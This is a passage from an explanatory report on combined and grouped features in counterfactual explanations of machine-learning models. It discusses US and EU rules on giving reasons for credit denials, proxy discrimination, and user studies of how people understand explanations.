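Categories gave higher fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, by 6.05 percentage points on average, a statistically significant difference. Flickr and the dating site account for most of this gain, and without them the average is about 2.4 points. The differences in stability and accuracy are not significant. Unusually, on the dating site the rules on single features were more accurate than the model they approximated (94 per cent against 83). Ramon and colleagues conclude that such data may not need a complicated model.

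The Flickr result shows why grouping can help. The model labels about 37 per cent of the pictures as popular, so a rule that always answered "not popular" would agree with it about 63 per cent of the time. Rules on single features did hardly better, at 63.2 per cent, because testing for a feature that is present in very few pictures leaves nearly all the rest unsorted, whereas a category is present in many more. Across the nine data sets, the gain in fidelity was largest where the best category separated the model's answers much better than the best single feature did (a correlation of 0.81).

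As Ramon and colleagues allowed more categories, fidelity usually rose up to a point and then fell, while stability mostly fell. The large MovieLens set and the supermarket data needed only ten categories, and the same ones kept appearing in the rules. The airline tweets needed 700, and the rules were less stable than rules built on single words. Part of this instability comes from the categories, since the program forms new ones for each resampled data set. When Ramon and colleagues kept the categories fixed, stability rose.

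Fidelity, like the completeness of a list of concepts, measures how well the categories predict the model's answers. Changing a category might not change those answers, so high fidelity does not make a category safe to use in a counterfactual. Ramon and colleagues did not alter people's records and rerun the model to test whether the answers would change.

The case for grouping is also weaker for individual counterfactuals. Single films make poor general rules because most people have not watched them. This problem does not arise when explaining Sam's classification, because the search considers only films he has watched. The explanations SEDC finds are also already short.

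### Opposite effects inside a category

Grouping fails most badly when the members of a category push the model in different directions. Suppose a linear model adds up the weights of the films a person has watched and predicts "male" when the sum is high enough. An "action" category contains four films with weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Sam has watched all four, so they add nothing to his score. Skipping two of them could have lowered or raised his score by 4, depending on which two, so "two fewer action films" is as ambiguous as "total 20 lower".

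For any category in a linear model, one can separate what the category expresses from what it hides. Let $w_j$ be the weight of film $j$, $\bar w$ the average weight in the category, $x_j$ a 1 if the person has watched the film and 0 otherwise, and $n$ the number of films in the category that the person has watched:

$$\sum_j w_jx_j=\bar w\,n+\sum_j(w_j-\bar w)\,x_j$$

The term $\bar w\,n$ depends only on how many films she has watched, while the other sum depends on which ones. In the example $\bar w$ is zero, so the whole effect comes from the other sum, which the category hides. If people choose among the four films at random, the number they have watched doesn't help predict the model's answer, and a program that extracts rules would probably leave the category out. A reader might then conclude that action films make no difference, even though "Die Hard" alone could change the result.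 If the weights were 2.2, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8 instead, any two films would add between 3.7 and 4.3, so the category would hide very little.

Ramon and colleagues did not test for cancellation, but one of their comparisons is consistent with it. On the large MovieLens set, rules based on the 18 genres that come with the data had a fidelity of 71.5 per cent. This was below the 75.5 per cent for single films and no better than always giving the model's more common answer. The ten categories from matrix factorisation reached 78.9 per cent, so having too few categories does not explain the genres' low fidelity. Genres may have done worse because a genre can mix films that attract mostly men with films that attract mostly women. Matrix factorisation groups films that the same people watch, and a model of gender is likely to treat those alike. On the Facebook data, expert categories did better than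 single features. Fifty of them gave a fidelity of 77.7 per cent, compared with 75.1 per cent for single pages and 81.7 per cent for the categories that the program formed.

Ramon and colleagues record shares instead of counts, which makes their categories ambiguous in another way, even if every film in a category has the same weight. Sam's share of action films falls if he watches fewer of them, but also if he watches more comedies. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe the same constraint with the hours of a day. Time spent on work, exercise, sleep and everything else has to add up to 24 hours, so nobody can exercise more without doing less of something else, and the effect of the exercise cannot be isolated from the effect of what it replaces. Anyone giving a counterfactual about a share therefore needs to specify which other shares change.

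The program can split a category with mixed effects by the direction of those effects, for example into action films that raise the score for "male" and action films that lower it. For a linear model, the sign of each film's weight gives the direction. A nonlinear model may respond to a film differently depending on what else the person has watched, so the program would have to remove films from many people's records and see which way the score moves. Effects cancel less within the new categories, but "action films that lower the score" describes the model's behaviour rather than the films, so readers would still need examples to know which films it covers.

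## What combined features hide from the people affected

An analyst who doubts a combined feature can split it or run the model on many inputs that share its value. A refused loan applicant can do neither, because she has only the explanation. A combined feature can describe the model exactly and still leave her with nothing to check, dispute or change.

One example is the external risk score in a data set that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition on explaining models. The data describe applicants for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), which are loans secured on a house. Most columns cover one aspect of a person's credit file, such as the number of months since the last missed payment, but one column, ExternalRiskEstimate, is itself a score. The data dictionary describes it as a consolidated version of risk markers but does not list the markers.

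Suppose a lender approves everyone whose external score is at least 72 and ignores everything else. An applicant with a score of 66 learns that 72 would have been enough. This is true however she reaches 72, so the score, a combined feature, is unambiguous for this model. The table shows some invented entries used to calculate her score.

| Entry behind the score | Score without it | What she could do |
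|---|---|---|
| Another person's missed payment, filed under her name | 73 | Have the file corrected |
| A deduction for the neighbourhood she lives in | 72 | Complain |
| Card balances close to the limit | 74 | Pay some of them off |
| A credit history of only two years | 75 | Wait |

Any of the four changes would get her the loan, but she can't identify any of them from the number 72. She doesn't know that her file contains an error or that she may have grounds for a complaint, so she might wait for years when sending a letter would be enough to get the loan.

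The lender cannot break the score into its parts either if another company calculates it and supplies only the total. The score also probably draws on the same credit file as the other features, so a counterfactual search that lowers the card balance but holds the score fixed will underestimate how much paying off the card would help.

### Reasons for a credit denial in US law

Since the 1970s, the United States has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of its 1976 amendments. Lawmakers wanted refused applicants to learn, for example, that they had moved to the area too recently or had just changed jobs, not just that they did not meet the lender's standards.

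Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal grounds for the decision, according to the text reproduced by BankersOnline. A lender may not simply state that the applicant fell short of its internal policies or failed to reach a qualifying score on its scoring system. The lender's total score, the broadest combined feature, is therefore not a sufficient reason on its own.

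The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit, as with the age of her car. But it need not explain how or why the factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

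A lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and naming the factors where she falls furthest short. The result depends on how the lender groups the factors. The figures here are invented:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 12 | 26 | 14 |
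| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 18 | −12 |

Missed payments rank first when the lender treats the factors separately. If it combines the last three into "credit history", their effects partly cancel out, leaving a combined shortfall of 8, and income ranks first. The notice would then direct her to her income, even though an error in her payment record might have done more damage.

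The ranking also doesn't show which changes would let her pass, as a counterfactual would. Her total is 77, and if the pass mark is 94, raising her points for either income or missed payments to the average would leave her below it. She would need to raise both, and the notice doesn't have to include that.

The rule is harder to apply when a lender uses a credit score from another company. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose the score, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (or five if one is the number of recent enquiries). According to the commentary, listing these key factors does not satisfy ECOA. If the lender refused credit because of overdue debts in the credit report, it has to give overdue debts as the reason. But if its model uses only the external score, that score is the factor it "actually scored", and the comments on section 1002.9 do not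 deal directly with this case. Naming the score would be accurate, but an applicant could reasonably object that it was not specific.

### The dispute over "purchasing history"

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that use complex models against ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample forms when that item did not match the real reason. Regulation B already had an example of a reason that is too broad. A lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references".

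The circular applied the same reasoning to data about people's behaviour. Suppose a card issuer lowers a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. The bureau thought that citing "purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and that the issuer would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the type of goods. Similarly, if a lender refused an applicant because its model counted her profession against her, citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believed that her profession mattered because of her future earnings.

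The shopping example is based on a 2008 dispute in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer who is told only that the reason was her "purchasing history" might cut back on restaurants. If the lender specifies pawn shops, she can stop shopping there, or point out that she has never been to one and that somebody else must have used her card.

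Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), two lawyers at Covington & Burling, argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the circular contradicted the bureau's own commentary, which does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Giving details about a customer's purchases, they argued, would in effect explain how or why her purchasing history counted against her. They also read the circular as setting a stricter standard for complex models, although an earlier circular had described the requirement as the same for every kind of model. They further complained that the bureau had created legal uncertainty, had consulted nobody and was hostile to new technology.

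The argument about "how or why" depends on what counts as a factor. "Length of residence" identifies one input without describing its effect, while "purchasing history" can cover thousands of inputs. If the model has a separate input for pawn shops, naming it identifies the factor that counted without explaining how or why, so the circular is consistent with the commentary. The objection is stronger if the model uses a single purchasing score, because "purchasing history" then describes the factor scored. But on that reading, a lender could avoid giving specific reasons by combining its data before they reach the model.

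Mogilnicki and Stein also warned that guidance issued without consultation is easy for the next administration to rescind. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals may not be final, because the bureau is still reviewing its guidance. The regulation stayed in force, and the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, has the same comments on specific reasons as before. Lenders must still give specific reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance that "purchasing history" is probably too broad.

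### What the word "income" can cover

A lender that treats income as a single feature may be judging both its amount and whether it will last. *Compliance question of the month* (2026), in the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal*, discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident. The applicant had a strong credit score, stable employment and enough income, but the bank doubted that the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason.

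The association answered that "insufficient income" would be inaccurate, and so would "immigration status" if that was not the actual reason. It suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". An applicant who is told "insufficient income" might look for a better-paid job, but a higher salary would not resolve the bank's doubt about whether the income will continue. Evidence that the present job will last would be more useful. This is a trade association's advice, not a ruling, but it follows the regulation's requirement of accuracy.

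A lender's income figure can also leave out money the applicant receives. The commentary allows a lender to add up all the income an applicant states, or to assess each part and disregard any it finds unreliable. Suppose an applicant receives $3,000 a month in wages and $1,000 in child support. The lender requires $3,500 and disregards the child support, so it refuses her for insufficient income. The explanation "If your income had been $500 higher, you would have been approved" is true of the lender's total, but it hides the fact that the lender disregarded $1,000 she already receives.

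She may only need to show that the child support payments are dependable, rather than earn more. The commentary lists evidence that a lender may consider, such as a court order and a record of regular payments. It also forbids lenders to exclude child support automatically, so they must base any exclusion on the applicant's actual circumstances. If this lender disregards child support for everyone, she has grounds for a complaint, but being told "insufficient income" gives her no reason to suspect that it does.

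### The European ruling on variations in personal data

Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without saying which way it has to change, or by how much. A counterfactual supplies that information, and the European Union's highest court has suggested that people may be entitled to it.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such a company to explain. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe its procedure so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far a variation in those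 data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

The ruling presents the counterfactual as one suitable form of explanation, so companies may be able to comply in other ways. The press release doesn't discuss scores built from combined variables, where someone has to decide which level to vary. Suppose a credit agency adds a payment index to a debt index and recommends a contract when the total reaches 100. A customer disputes an unpaid phone bill in her file, and the bill lowers her payment index by 6 and her debt index by 4.

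| Change | Payment index | Debt index | Total | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 42 | 92 | No |
| Payment index 8 higher | 58 | 42 | 100 | Yes |
| Bill removed from the payment index only | 56 | 42 | 98 | No |
| Bill removed from the file | 56 | 46 | 102 | Yes |

"Payment index 8 higher" is a valid counterfactual, but the customer can't tell from it which of her data to question. A program that varies one index at a time would also give the false result that correcting the bill is not enough, because it ignores the bill's effect on the other index. To find the bill's full effect, the agency has to change the bill in the file and recalculate everything that depends on it.

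This seems the better way to apply the ruling, because the customer has to understand how the agency used her data, and she cannot check an index against her own records. A company might still argue that varying the index is enough, since an index is also information about her.

The agency can run this test because it holds both the file and the formula, whereas a phone operator that receives only the total could not. The court also ruled that companies that consider the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

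### Colorado's right to see and correct the data

A new law in Colorado gives people more access to the data behind a decision. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 14 May 2026 and that it replaces an earlier law on high-risk AI systems. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

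The Colorado General Assembly's act, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, defines an "adverse outcome" to include decisions that deny, revoke or materially reduce a consumer's access. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the company using the tool must give the consumer a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days of such an outcome. The consumer can also request the personal data the tool used, have factual errors corrected and ask for a human review.

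*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks must show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse a loan. A person who reviews the decision must be able to override it, consider the primary evidence and understand the principal factors behind the tool's output, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM, but the company has to offer a review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

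The applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment could spot it if she had access to the data, even if the explanation names only a combined feature. Access would help less if the lender held only the external score. The lender might have recorded the score of 66 correctly, so its own data would contain no factual error, and she would need to see the file behind the score. A complete list of entries also doesn't show which ones mattered. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify what companies disclose after an adverse outcome, and these could settle how specifically companies must describe the tool's role.

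### The case for broader reasons

Lenders have some good reasons to be less specific. The real cause may be broad. Suppose an applicant is 30 points short because 300 purchases each lowered her score by a tenth of a point. Any four of them would explain less than half a point, so "purchasing history" is the most accurate short description. Broad explanations can also be easy to understand, like the 1976 example of an "already over-extended financial situation", which combines a person's debts and her means of paying them.

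This argument applies only when the effect is spread out. If purchases at pawn shops account for most of the shortfall, naming them takes no more space than "purchasing history" and gives the customer far more information.

Another worry is that people will game the model. If a lender discloses that two more pets would have earned approval, as in Freiesleben's example, applicants can invent pets. A vaguer reason such as "household details" would make this harder. The risk is much smaller for income, which a lender can check against payslips, and for debt, since an applicant who pays off her debts to get approved becomes a safer borrower. Gaming is mainly a problem with features that are easy to fake and have little to do with repayment. The lender could verify those features or drop them from the model, which would also improve its decisions.

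Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold thresholds and weights than to withhold the names of factors. A competitor learns little from knowing that a lender considers late payments, but could reconstruct part of the model from thousands of exact counterfactuals. Regulation B compromises by requiring lenders to name the factor but not to explain its effect. This protects most of the formula, but an applicant may learn that her length of residence counted against her without learning how long she would have to stay. Under the European approach, an authority or court can examine the secret information, so the company does not decide alone what the applicant may see.

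### Proxies inside a combined feature

A combined feature can also hide discrimination. A proxy is a variable that carries information about something the model doesn't read directly. For example, a model without race as an input can still use a person's neighbourhood, which predicts race wherever people live in segregated areas. If neighbourhood is one component of a "stability" score, the name gives no hint of it. The table shows invented average points for two racial groups:

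| Component of "stability" | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 10 | 12 |
| Years at address | 11 | 13 |
| Neighbourhood | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 31 |

The groups differ by 4 points in total but by 8 on neighbourhood, because group B does better on the other components. An auditor who sees only the total would underestimate the effect of neighbourhood. Changing an applicant's recorded race would not reveal this effect either, since race is not an input to the model. To find it, the auditor has to vary the neighbourhood alone and recalculate the score.

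The concern also applies to ordinary financial records. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Regulation B's commentary allows no protected characteristic except age as a variable in a scoring system. Whether a system counts as scoring age depends on how finely the lender divides its applicants. A system with one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else is not treated as scoring age. If the lender divides the older applicants further, so that the elderly fall into a narrower range, the system does score age, and the lender must make sure that elderly applicants' age doesn't count against them.

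Proxies are harder to regulate. In the United States, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral criterion could break the law if it disadvantaged a protected group, which is known as disparate impact. The National Law Review reports that the CFPB removed this test in a rule published on 22 April 2026. The bureau argued that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and does not mention effects. It also worried that liability for disparate impact could lead lenders to balance race in their decisions. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis.

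For the stability score, a complaint under Regulation B would now have to show that someone included or used neighbourhood intending to discriminate. The gap in points would not be enough. A combined feature makes intention harder to prove, because an applicant who is told only "stability" doesn't know that neighbourhood is part of it. If a program formed the feature automatically, as matrix factorisation does with film categories, perhaps nobody chose its components. The duty to give specific reasons did not change, and the 2023 circular had described detecting discrimination as one purpose of that duty. The duty may now be one of the few ways for an applicant to learn that a proxy affected her.

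The amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and opponents have challenged it in two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. The amended rule applies to lenders unless a court sets it aside.

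## Choosing the level of detail for an audience

US law requires a lender's reasons to be specific, but a specific reason can still confuse the person who reads it. Researchers who test explanations on people usually measure understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's output for new cases, or ask which explanation people prefer, trust or find satisfying. People may like a feature that does little to help them understand the model, so the two kinds of result can differ.

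Tests of either kind are rare. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21 per cent of them included any test with users, and about 7 per cent tested a specific property of the method they proposed.

### Yes/no features and numbers

Warren, Keane and Byrne measured both understanding and preference in their own experiment, using a simulated app, SafeLimit, that classifies people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to two categorical features (gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty) and three numerical ones (units of alcohol, body weight and length of the drinking period).

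The 127 participants first judged 40 people described by these features, and saw the app's answer after each judgement. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a cause, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third saw only the answer. All three groups then judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations, and were told each time to consider one particular feature.

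| Group | Participants | Correct answers, both phases | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Answer only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactuals were 4.6 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the answer, a small but statistically significant difference. The group that saw causes did not differ significantly in accuracy from either of the others, but its ratings showed clearly less satisfaction and trust than the counterfactual group's. The accuracy figures do not support the conclusion that counterfactuals explain the app much better than causes do, though someone who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that.

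Improvement also depended on the type of feature. Participants became more accurate on gender and stomach fullness between the first phase and the second, but not on units, weight or duration. This pattern did not differ reliably between the three groups, so Warren and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice with these features rather than to the explanations.

They also suggest that the number of different values may matter more than whether a feature is categorical. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each, while weight and duration had many. Units, weight and duration are all numbers, but units had only a few values, and participants in the second phase were more accurate on units than on the other two. A categorical feature with many values, such as occupation, might therefore be as hard to learn as a numerical one.

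The choice of cases may also have made the two-valued features easier. The researchers used a case for a feature only if changing that feature alone would change the app's answer. The formula gives a woman a higher alcohol level than an otherwise identical man, so every woman in the gender cases should have been over the limit and every man under it. A participant who noticed this could answer all the gender cases with one rule. No such rule works for weight, because a person who weighs 80 kilograms could be over or under the limit depending on how much they drank.

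*Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023) reported the alcohol experiment and a new, larger one. According to *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), the two experiments had more than 330 participants in total, and participants predicted the system's answers better with counterfactual explanations than with causal explanations or none. They also found changes to categorical features easier to interpret than changes that mixed categorical and numerical features.

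### Converting numbers into categories

If people understand categories better than numbers, a program could convert numbers into categories before showing them. *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* (Warren, Smyth and Keane) compared two ways of doing this on seven data sets.

The first splits each numerical feature at its median and calls the two halves "low" and "high". The median weight in the alcohol data was 94 kilograms, so a change from 90 to 100 becomes a change from low to high. A change from 100 to 115 disappears, because both weights are high. When the program accepted only counterfactuals in which every change remained visible, it could explain about 39 per cent of cases. When it required only one change to remain visible, the figure rose to about 80 per cent, but some explanations still contained numbers.

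The second way describes the new value as "higher" or "lower" than the old one. Every change still shows, but the reader doesn't learn how large it has to be. A loan applicant who reads that she needed "a higher income" can't tell whether another £1,000 would have been enough. Warren and colleagues suggest adding the original figures for readers who need them. They did not test either version on people, so the gain in understanding is still a prediction.

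### Broad reasons for adverts and specific ones for loans

The level of detail people prefer can depend on the decision. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between pairs of explanations that differed in level of detail, number of features and format. For an advert, a specific feature was a website the person had visited, such as "fashionata.com", and the broad feature was "fashion".

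In the first experiment, 216 people each made six choices about adverts and six about refused loans. In the second, 960 people made six choices each about one kind of loan decision. The loan was for either a laptop or a mortgage, and the lender had either approved or refused it. From the choices, the researchers estimated a score $\beta$ for specific features and $-\beta$ for broad ones. If two explanations are otherwise equally attractive, the probability that a respondent with average preferences chooses the specific one is

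$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published scores.

| Decision | Respondents | $\beta$ for specific features | Probability of choosing the specific explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | 216 | −0.174 | 41% |
| Loan refused (first experiment) | 216 | 0.340 | 66% |
| Laptop loan approved | 241 | 0.493 | 73% |
| Mortgage approved | 242 | 0.483 | 72% |
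| Laptop loan refused | 233 | 0.499 | 73% |
| Mortgage refused | 244 | 0.661 | 79% |

Respondents preferred specific features for every kind of loan decision and broad features for adverts, though the preference for adverts was weaker. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this from a psychological theory. They reasoned that people think in general terms early in a purchase, when they see an advert, and in details later, when they have already applied for a loan. They accept that there may be other explanations, such as people finding a list of the websites they visited intrusive.

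Respondents also preferred explanations with six features to those with three in most conditions. For adverts and approved loans, they preferred ranked lists of contributing features to counterfactuals, but they had no clear preference for refused loans.

These results show only which level of detail respondents preferred when they imagined themselves in another person's place. The researchers did not test whether either level helped them understand the decision. Someone might choose "fashion" because it is quick to read and still not know which visits led to the advert. If some of the visits grouped under "fashion" made the advert more likely and others made it less likely, the broad feature would hide that too.

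### How hard each change is for each person

Barocas and colleagues objected that a distance based on a lender's data doesn't measure how hard a change would be for the applicant. Choudhury and colleagues tried to learn this difficulty from people's choices, using hypothetical loan refusals and five features: income, credit score, employment type, education and the amount requested.

In a pilot, 20 people chose between pairs of counterfactuals, one nearer by an unweighted distance and the other nearer by a distance with weights that the researchers had set. Participants chose the one nearer by the unweighted distance 64 per cent of the time, so the researchers' weights matched their choices less well than no weights did. Participants also disagreed about which features were hardest to change. Two found the loan amount easiest, but one of them found education hardest and the other found credit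 score hardest.

For the main study, the researchers recruited 43 people, of whom 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, each participant made 25 choices between two ways of getting a loan approved. The researchers did not ask for weights directly. They inferred a weight $w_i$ for each feature from the choices and used it in the distance

$$d(x,x')=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x_i'|}{\mathrm{Range}_i}$$

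where $\mathrm{Range}_i$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature $i$. Suppose an applicant could either raise her income by 10 per cent of its range or cut the loan by 15 per cent of its range. With equal weights, the income change is nearer. If income has twice the weight of the loan amount for her, the distances are 0.20 and 0.15, and the smaller loan is nearer.

In the second interview, participants chose between a counterfactual nearest by the ordinary distance and one nearer by their own weights. They chose the second 80 per cent of the time. Many also rejected changes beyond certain limits. One participant said they could not raise their income by more than 20 per cent without changing jobs. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a real applicant could state such limits before the search begins.

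The study also tested whether people prefer rounded figures. Participants chose between an exact target, such as an income of $5,257.29 a month, and a rounded one, such as $5,500. They chose each about half the time and explained their choices by how easy or beneficial the change would be.

Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and weights into a model of how people choose. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but these came from the same study the researchers had used to design it. They also recruited most participants through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. The participants' choices show which changes they preferred, but not whether they understood the lender's model or could have made those changes.

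### What experts asked for in five fields

Most of these participants were members of the public. Professionals who use a model at work may need different features. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) found this when they built models and explanation tools in five fields (*The Need for Interpretable Features*).

| Field | Readers | What caused difficulty | What readers found more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
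| Child welfare | Social workers who screen reports of abuse | Wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" | Plain statements and named categories |
| Heart surgery | Six clinicians | Averages and other summaries | The original signals over time |
| Computer security | Analysts who look for attacks | Counts, such as the number of failed requests | The log entries behind the counts |
| Online courses | Instructors and course designers | Many separate measures, such as hours of video watched | Broader concepts, such as "participation" |
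| Satellite monitoring | Six experts who look for faults | Estimates that looked like real measurements | A mark on each estimated value |

The child-welfare model used more than 400 features to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. People had chosen the features by hand and described them in ordinary language, so the features met many papers' definition of interpretable. But most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation.

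Better wording solves only part of this problem. One expert read that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the risk score. The expert understood the feature but could not imagine why it would protect a child from abuse. Removing the feature from the explanation would make the model look more sensible than it is, since the model would still use it.

The surgeons and security analysts wanted more detail than the model's features gave them, while the instructors wanted less, partly because of the work they do. A security analyst has to investigate particular domain names, which a count of failed requests doesn't identify. An instructor who wants to know how a class is doing can use "participation" directly, as long as she can find out what went into it.

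These accounts of what readers asked for and found confusing don't show that the preferred features improved understanding. A surgeon who sees a patient's full pulse signal may trust the explanation more without predicting the model's output any better. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that measured how interpretable features were in a user study.

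### Undoing what was done for the model

Zytek and colleagues used these projects to draw up a list of properties a feature can have. Several of their examples come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower |
| Model-compatible | The model can run on it without an error | "Colour is blue: TRUE" |
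| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Horsepower on a standardised scale |
| Readable | It uses words or codes the reader knows | "Age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | It uses the reader's natural phrasing | "Gender: male", but not "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity the reader can reason about | Age, but perhaps not the logarithm of humidity |
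| Meaningful | The reader has reason to connect it with the outcome | Horsepower, but not colour |
| Abstract concept | Experts have combined several measures into one idea | Participation in a course |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | Average heart rate shown with the original signal |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it from the raw data | "Total miles travelled per year" |

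Developers mostly need the first three properties. People who make decisions with a model, and people its decisions affect, mostly need the next three. The last four can help anyone.

Preparing data for a model often removes properties that readers need. In a forest data set, for example, an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes 0.784 on a standardised scale, and the name of a wilderness area becomes four yes/no columns. Zytek and colleagues argue that an explanation should reverse these steps. Doing so improves the wording of a counterfactual and can also prevent impossible inputs. A search that changes "area is Rawah" from true to false must also make one of the other three columns true, or the edited input describes a forest in no area.

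Some changes that make features easier to understand also remove detail. A program can replace an elevation with a zone that ecologists recognise, such as "subalpine", group children as infants, toddlers and teenagers, or combine referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. A standardised value can be converted back to exactly one elevation, but a zone or total covers many different inputs, so whoever builds the explanation should check how much the model's output varies within it.

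### Who chooses the features

Developers know which inputs the model uses and can run such checks, but they may not know what readers find natural, and they may also have something to hide. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises the risk score for black people. A developer could put race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", so that the explanation no longer shows the effect of race.

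Domain experts can supply groupings that mean something in their field, such as stages of child development. But if they accept only features that already make sense to them, the explanation may leave out an unexpected pattern, which could be a fault in the model or a real discovery.

Users can also choose features themselves. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) adapts LIME so that a user can outline an object, such as a mole in a photograph of skin, or upload a ready-made outline. The program then divides the areas inside and outside the outline into as many smaller segments as the user wants, and LIME scores each one. No segment crosses the outline, so the mole and the skin around it remain separate features.

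The user can also recolour, enlarge, rotate, move or remove the outlined area and run the model again. In one test, a skin-disease model classified a lesion as an ordinary mole with 55 per cent probability. When the researchers changed the lesion's colour, the model classified it as a benign keratosis-like lesion with 99.8 per cent probability. When they removed hairs from the picture instead, the probability of a mole fell to 34 per cent and melanoma became the most likely class. Hairs should not affect the diagnosis, so the change may be due to a fault in the model, or to marks that the editing left behind.

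Twenty people compared LIMEcraft with ordinary LIME on five everyday photographs and filled in a questionnaire. They rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, and some of the largest differences were in how well the segments' borders fitted. They disagreed about whether editing the image made the model's weaknesses easier to find. The study recorded users' opinions but did not measure whether they found more faults or predicted the model's answers better.

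Hryniewska and colleagues warn that a person who doesn't notice a lesion will not mark it. Similarly, in the scanned documents discussed earlier, a user who thinks an invoice is recognisable by its table of prices would outline the table but might miss the small identification code that the network relied on. Automatic segments can reveal such a cue if they are fine enough, so hand-drawn segments work better as an addition to them than as a replacement.

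*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* compares people's edits with a program's for images that a model got wrong and reports that the human and machine explanations differ.

### A procedure for choosing features

Suppose a card issuer lowers a customer's credit limit because of her purchases and wants to explain the decision to her. It could choose the features in six steps.

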